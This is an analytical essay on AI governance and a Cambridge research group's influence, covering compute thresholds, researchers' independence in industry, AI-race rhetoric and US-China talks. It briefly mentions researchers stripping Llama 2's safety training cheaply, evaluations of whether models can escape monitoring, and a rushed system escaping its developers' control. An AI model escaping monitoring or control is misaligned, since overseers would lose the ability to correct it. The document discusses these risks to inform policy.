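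Large collections of chips are *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A building with that kind of power supply is hard to hide, although an owner could put it underground or inside another industrial site. Chips are also *excludable*, because whoever holds them can cut a user off. A published algorithm, by contrast, is easy to copy and share, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are *quantifiable*, since officials can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second.

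Finally, very few firms make advanced AI chips. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips for data centres. A government that can influence one of these companies can therefore affect AI developers almost everywhere.

Sastry and colleagues described three ways governments could use this control. Governments could learn more about the industry by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs, or by keeping an international register of chips. They could change who gets computing power, for example by paying for academics to use it. They could also enforce rules, perhaps with chips that run a risky training job only after several parties have approved it. Sastry and colleagues presented these as possibilities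 and disagreed about which were desirable.

They acknowledged that controls on computing power have limits. Some dangerous systems may need little of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models needed. Researchers had also removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using one chip and $200, far below anything a government could monitor. Controls also encourage smuggling and can threaten privacy. A state that decides who may use large computers could abuse that power, or big companies could turn it against smaller rivals. The paper therefore recommended leaving consumer hardware alone and reviewing the controls regularly.

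### What a training threshold catches

The simplest form of compute governance is a threshold, which places extra duties on developers of any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ and required companies to tell the government about such training runs and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

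Figures in Sastry and colleagues can be used to convert these numbers into chip time and rental costs. An H100 chip can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second, but training typically uses only part of that capacity. At 30 per cent, one chip performs about 297 trillion operations a second and would need roughly 34 billion seconds, or 9.4 million hours, to complete 10²⁵ operations. Renting a chip cost about $5.60 an hour.

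| | EU threshold, 10²⁵ | 2023 US threshold, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 9.4 million | 94 million |
| Time on 20,000 chips | About 19 days | About 195 days |
| Rental cost | About $52 million | About $520 million |

Sastry and colleagues wrote that buying 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. That minimum is true but far too low on their own assumptions, because they calculated it for GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth as many. Either way, a student or a small start-up could not afford to train such a model, which was the purpose of setting the threshold so high. At the time, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶.

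A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the EU's threshold in the third. Sastry and colleagues expected this problem, but argued that the most capable models of any given year would still need the most computing power and come from a few companies that governments could watch.

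Evidence from 2026 supports the worry more than the reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule based only on the American threshold would not have covered them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said reliance on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead.

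In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the opening writer thought the news was bad for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large data centres. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need. Nesov's point is fair, but it still leaves the regulator with a threshold that only some frontier models cross.

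The threshold is still useful as an easy way to decide which models to examine first. The EU's law allows for this, since the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's own proposal combines tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new systems, with outside evaluators taking part. Sastry and colleagues had likewise expected better measures of capability to allow better-targeted rules.

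This does not make the thresholds a Cambridge achievement, because the American order came out four months before the compute paper and European negotiators had settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023. The case for Cambridge influence is slightly better for another part of the order, which told officials to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a very large training run. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 paper co-written by Whittlestone, a former member of the group, as one of several that had proposed such checks before the order.

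### Avin in government and Belfield in industry

Avin's influence at AISI is better documented than any effect of the reports, because he had a leading role in deciding how to spend public money. According to CSER, he was to run the systemic AI safety grants with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute. The partners were the Alan Turing Institute and UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder. The grants were for research on protecting society from AI risks, such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, while still benefiting from the technology. The government announced £8.5 million for the programme in May 2024 and opened a £4 million first round that October, for about twenty projects of up to £200,000 each. The most promising could receive further funding for longer projects.

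The 2018 report covered fake videos and automated cyberattacks, and called for public and private money to draw researchers to the subject. The grants closely match the report, but by 2024 many other people shared its concerns. Avin also had some practical experience of advising companies as an ethics adviser to Machine Intelligence Garage, a British programme for AI start-ups, according to his profile on the University of Cambridge's AI website. The *Science* article cites that programme's ethics framework as early progress towards proper records of how developers build their systems.

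Belfield came to AI policy from party politics, having worked as senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour member of the shadow cabinet before he joined CSER. According to his University of Oxford biography, he advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, the EU, the United Nations, the OECD and leading technology companies while at the centre, which tripled in size in his first five years. The biography does not describe the advice he gave, so his papers are better evidence of his contribution. His later post at an AI company shows that the company valued his expertise, but only a record of a changed policy would show that he influenced it.

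### Can researchers stay independent?

People who take a salary from an AI company may become less willing to criticise it. Some of the best support for this objection comes from Avin's and Belfield's own papers. Avin and colleagues warned that experts may have little incentive to deal with harms from the organisations that employ them. Sastry and colleagues worried that as academics leave for industry, fewer people remain to train doctoral students or check companies' claims. The problem existed before Belfield changed jobs. The 2020 report had five lead authors, of whom two worked at OpenAI and a third had done part of the work there.

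The usual reply is that companies and governments need people who understand the risks. This is a strong argument for working in government, since AISI could not judge research on AI safety without such people, and Avin kept his university post during the secondment, which should have made it easier to disagree with ministers. The case for working at companies is more mixed. Employees do sometimes change what their employer does, as Belfield argued in a 2020 article on activism in the AI community. Sastry and colleagues cite the article on Project Maven, a US military contract from which Google withdrew after its staff protested. But one policy researcher working quietly inside a company has much less power than many employees protesting in public.

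One way to judge advice from people inside companies is to ask whether it would disadvantage their employer. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a 10²⁵ threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal easier to trust than a call for licences that only the largest companies could afford. However, this test covers only what people publish, and those who lose their independence may show it mainly by no longer making certain criticisms.

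## The case against an AI race and for cooperation with China

People who call AI development a race present it as a contest between countries or companies that one side must win. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argued that this rhetoric carries risks separate from those of any actual race. The paper was written in 2017, the year China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 and American fears of losing to China took hold. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued that one popular version of the race does not exist. He also set out, with Whittlestone and three other researchers, how China and the West could cooperate on AI governance despite their differences.

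### What race talk can do without a race

An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it could make conflict between states more likely. Talk of a race can have the same effects by changing what each side expects. Suppose two companies are about to finish equally powerful systems, and each must decide whether to run six months of safety tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one runs the tests, the other finishes first. Each company would lose 100 points in a disaster. The probability of a disaster is 2 per cent if the winner tested its system and 20 per cent if it did not. The table gives the expected scores for a large and a small prize.

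| | Prize of 100 points | Prize of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 48 each | 8 each |
| Only one tests | −20 for the tester, 80 for the other | −20 for the tester, 0 for the other |
| Neither tests | 30 each | −10 each |

With the large prize, each company does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, even though both would gain if both tested. With the small prize, a company should test if it expects its rival to test, since 8 is better than 0, and skip the tests if it expects its rival to skip them. Race talk can therefore do damage even when nobody is racing yet, by exaggerating the prize or by convincing each side that the other will not hold back.

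Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to help reduce these risks, and they briefly explored how presenting the rush to build powerful AI differently could encourage collaboration. A government might justify its AI programme by the diseases it hopes to treat, a goal that another country's success would also advance. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* jointly won the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

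### The "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later criticism is aimed at the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, rather than at competition in general. He calls this story a "dangerous fiction", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He was criticising Washington's use of the idea of decisive advantage, which owes much to Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute when Ó hÉigeartaigh worked there.

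Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence comes mainly from the Chinese government's stated goals and spending. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and their plans concentrated on getting ordinary firms to use AI. According to Transformer, the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The government also had not tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a large state project would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

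Public plans are good evidence of what a government wants its ministries and companies to do, but they cannot rule out a secret programme. A very large one would be hard to hide, though, because big data centres are easy to detect. The evidence may also go out of date, which is a more serious problem. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says cautiously that it will explore paths to general AI. In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither development shows that China has started racing, but they make it harder to treat superintelligence as a purely American preoccupation.

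Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also accept that the two countries will remain rivals in AI. They worry that the story of an AI race may come true, because if Chinese leaders believe that America is seeking permanent dominance, they may decide that they have to race after all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the same point, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has at least reached other scholars.

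### How companies used the story

The Transformer article draws on a then-forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor. They trace how technology companies used the threat of China in lobbying. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, using competition with China to argue for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules on training data.

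People in the AI industry have used the idea of a race with China to argue for opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has cited the danger of China building powerful AI first as a reason for tighter export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If the goal of beating China can justify both selling it chips and refusing to, that goal does little to settle which policy is right.

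The story could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning, and the article accepts that some advocates are sincere. Its evidence that companies made the argument is much better than its evidence that the argument changed policy. Palantir and Scale AI won large military contracts after urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to spend more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which cites Ó hÉigeartaigh, similarly describes how American politicians invoke the race to argue for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, contrasted out-innovating China with imposing burdensome European-style rules on developers.

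### Misunderstanding and real disagreement

If mistrust makes both sides skip the tests, reducing it is worth some effort even when doing so cannot change their interests. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between East Asia and the West. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone contributed equally to the paper.

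One of their examples is the translation of a phrase in China's 2017 plan, in which China spoke of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world by 2030". Some English versions had "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, concluded that China meant to dominate the industry. The paper concedes that the difference is small, but the second version sounds much more like a plan to beat everyone else.

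Social credit, another example, was a patchwork of separate schemes, with most scores coming from financial institutions, but Western commentators often described it as a single system that would rate all 1.4 billion Chinese citizens. People also assumed that China cared little about data privacy, yet in November 2019 its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for breaking privacy standards. Chinese observers made mistakes too, often treating America as the whole of the West and overlooking Europe's stricter privacy rules.

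These cases show that misunderstandings exist, but not how much they matter. Better translation will not reassure an American general worried about what Chinese weapons can do. China's use of AI to track Uighurs, which the paper mentions, is not a misunderstanding either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that deep disagreements would remain, including over the relation between the individual and the state. They also acknowledged that they had not properly analysed power and political tension.

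They responded to those disagreements by seeking an "overlapping consensus", which does not require shared reasons. In this it resembles the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas later recommended. Buddhism, for example, gives individual humans a much less special place in the universe than many Western philosophies do, but people from both traditions have found grounds for the same human rights. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had objected that rules reached in this way may become too thin to mean anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule with several independent justifications can be sturdier than a rule with only one, though this holds only if each side has a real reason to keep the rule.

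Most of the recommendations were for universities:

- joint research on where countries need common AI rules and where they can differ;
- translation of important papers and policy documents;
- major conferences that alternate between continents;
- exchanges for doctoral students and early-career researchers.

The paper argued that academics can speak to foreign colleagues more openly than officials can, and that experts have sometimes helped governments agree. During the Cold War, for example, arms control specialists gave Washington and Moscow a shared understanding of the nuclear problem.

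Some of this work had already begun. In July 2019 the group held a two-day workshop on trust with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions, including Peking University, Fudan University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yi Zeng works. Several participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese people. Several people who wrote the 2020 paper also belonged to an initiative for joint British and Chinese research. The workshop contributed directly to the paper, so its effect on the group's thinking is documented, but any effect on governments is much less clear.

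Shanghai's World AI Conference has become a main venue for such contacts, but talk of a race can hamper them. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance. At about the same time, the United States released its AI Action Plan, which began by stating that the country was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai, told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

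### A race in a room

Avin helped create Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about how governments and companies might behave as AI becomes more powerful. Teams of players represent states such as the United States and China, or leading AI companies. In each round they decide what research to pursue, which policies to adopt and whether to negotiate, and facilitators work out the consequences. Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and two co-authors reported in 2024 on 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements to limit the danger, but these were hard to keep.

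This resembles the example of the two companies, where cooperation is possible but depends on what each side expects of the other. But Intelligence Rising is weak evidence about how states would behave. A player who gives up a lead doesn't risk losing an election or a war, as a real president could. The designers also chose which technologies were dangerous and how likely accidents were, and people who ran the games drew the lessons. The game is more useful for showing officials how quickly a promise can break down than for predicting whether China would keep one.

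### The case for racing

The argument for staying ahead of China does not depend on China racing today. A government can change its priorities in months, while chip factories and skilled research teams take years to build. If an American system showed that AGI brought a military advantage, Beijing would have strong reason to want its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes this passage as the essence of the view it opposes. Altman and Amodei both hold that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building advanced AI first. An authoritarian government with such a lead could not be voted out, and it could use the lead to tighten its control at home and coerce other countries.

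A rival may not return the restraint, either. A country that delays a training run cannot easily check whether its rival is delaying too. If the rival carries on, the cautious country loses some of its lead and gains little safety, since the dangerous system will exist anyway. On this view, failing to race against a real opponent is a worse mistake than racing when there is none, because it could mean permanent subjection rather than wasted money.

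This last step is the weakest because racing can also lead to an irreversible mistake. If a rushed system escapes its developers' control, it may not matter which country built it. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to be more cautious, and a leader who expects to lose the race by pausing is unlikely to do that. An article in Lawfare adds that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors and that competition in military AI has no end point. Both points make permanent dominance less likely, though not impossible.

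Some forms of cooperation also require little trust. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, concedes much of the case for racing in its title, but argues that America has a security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development. Two rivals can both want to stop terrorists from getting AI's help with a biological weapon. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recommended talks limited to extreme risks and rejected a grand bargain as unrealistic and undesirable. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for such risks, with results that Anthropic's Jack Clark called similar to his company's.

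The replies are therefore better arguments against neglecting safety than against trying to stay ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case for talks remains strong, but the replies do not show that America could safely give up its lead.

### The same chips, two purposes

Some of his colleagues' work is awkward for this argument. In a 2024 paper, Belfield and his co-authors described features of advanced chips that make them useful for governing AI. The same features let the United States restrict China's access to the chips, which it did on a large scale in October 2022.

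The 2024 paper was published sixteen months after those controls, so it cannot have caused them. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that much of the key work on the controls was done by people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. That connects the policy to Ó hÉigeartaigh's wider circle at Oxford, but it does not show that anyone from Cambridge shaped it.

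The purpose of chip policy also changed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern with preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI became, in 2021–22, a concern with China in particular. Researchers who design a means of control cannot count on a government to use it as they intended.

Export controls do hamper Chinese AI companies. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said that its problem was bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A longer American lead could in principle leave more time for safety work. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that American experts also blame the controls for making cooperation on AI governance harder, and the controls give China a reason to make its own chips. By May 2026, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep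 chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), Beijing's push for self-sufficiency had made relief from the controls less urgent. If China succeeds, Washington will be less able to limit Chinese AI by withholding chips, and a register of the world's chips will need Beijing's consent. Compute governance would then depend more on cooperation with China, which the controls have made harder.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

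China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, more than three years after Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors had called in a philosophy journal for more cooperation. That fits their advice, but Britain could easily see without it that a summit on advanced AI would be incomplete without China. Progress was also limited, since the international network of AI safety institutes set up afterwards left out Chinese ones.

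The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is evidence against the Cambridge researchers' influence in Washington. Its title includes "Winning the Race", and it says the United States and its allies must win, eight years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against that language.

Less than a year later, after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the same administration and the Chinese government said they would hold official talks on AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, mentioned a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In September the two countries agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S.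 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The lobbying study cannot have prompted the talks, because the Transformer article itself mentions that officials were already considering them. Brookings, which had publicly urged the two presidents to restart a dialogue, is at least as likely to have helped. The talks are also narrower than Ó hÉigeartaigh wants. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

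The next day Bessent said that the two leaders had nevertheless agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is close to what the 2020 paper described, in which governments agree on a practical rule without sharing a philosophy. The paper also named military AI as an area where international agreement was especially important. But campaigners against autonomous weapons had also sought international agreement, and by 2018 28 countries supported a ban, so the resemblance does not show where the two leaders got the idea.

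On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" in which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposal is too general to trace to the Cambridge group by its content. Britain plans to pursue it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members of the G20, so the compact could bring the two rivals into one agreement, as the Cambridge group has long recommended. Eleven days before Burnham's call, Xi had also called for human control of AI in a speech in Shenzhen. Governments can easily agree on that principle, but they would still have to decide which systems it covers and how each could check that the others were complying.
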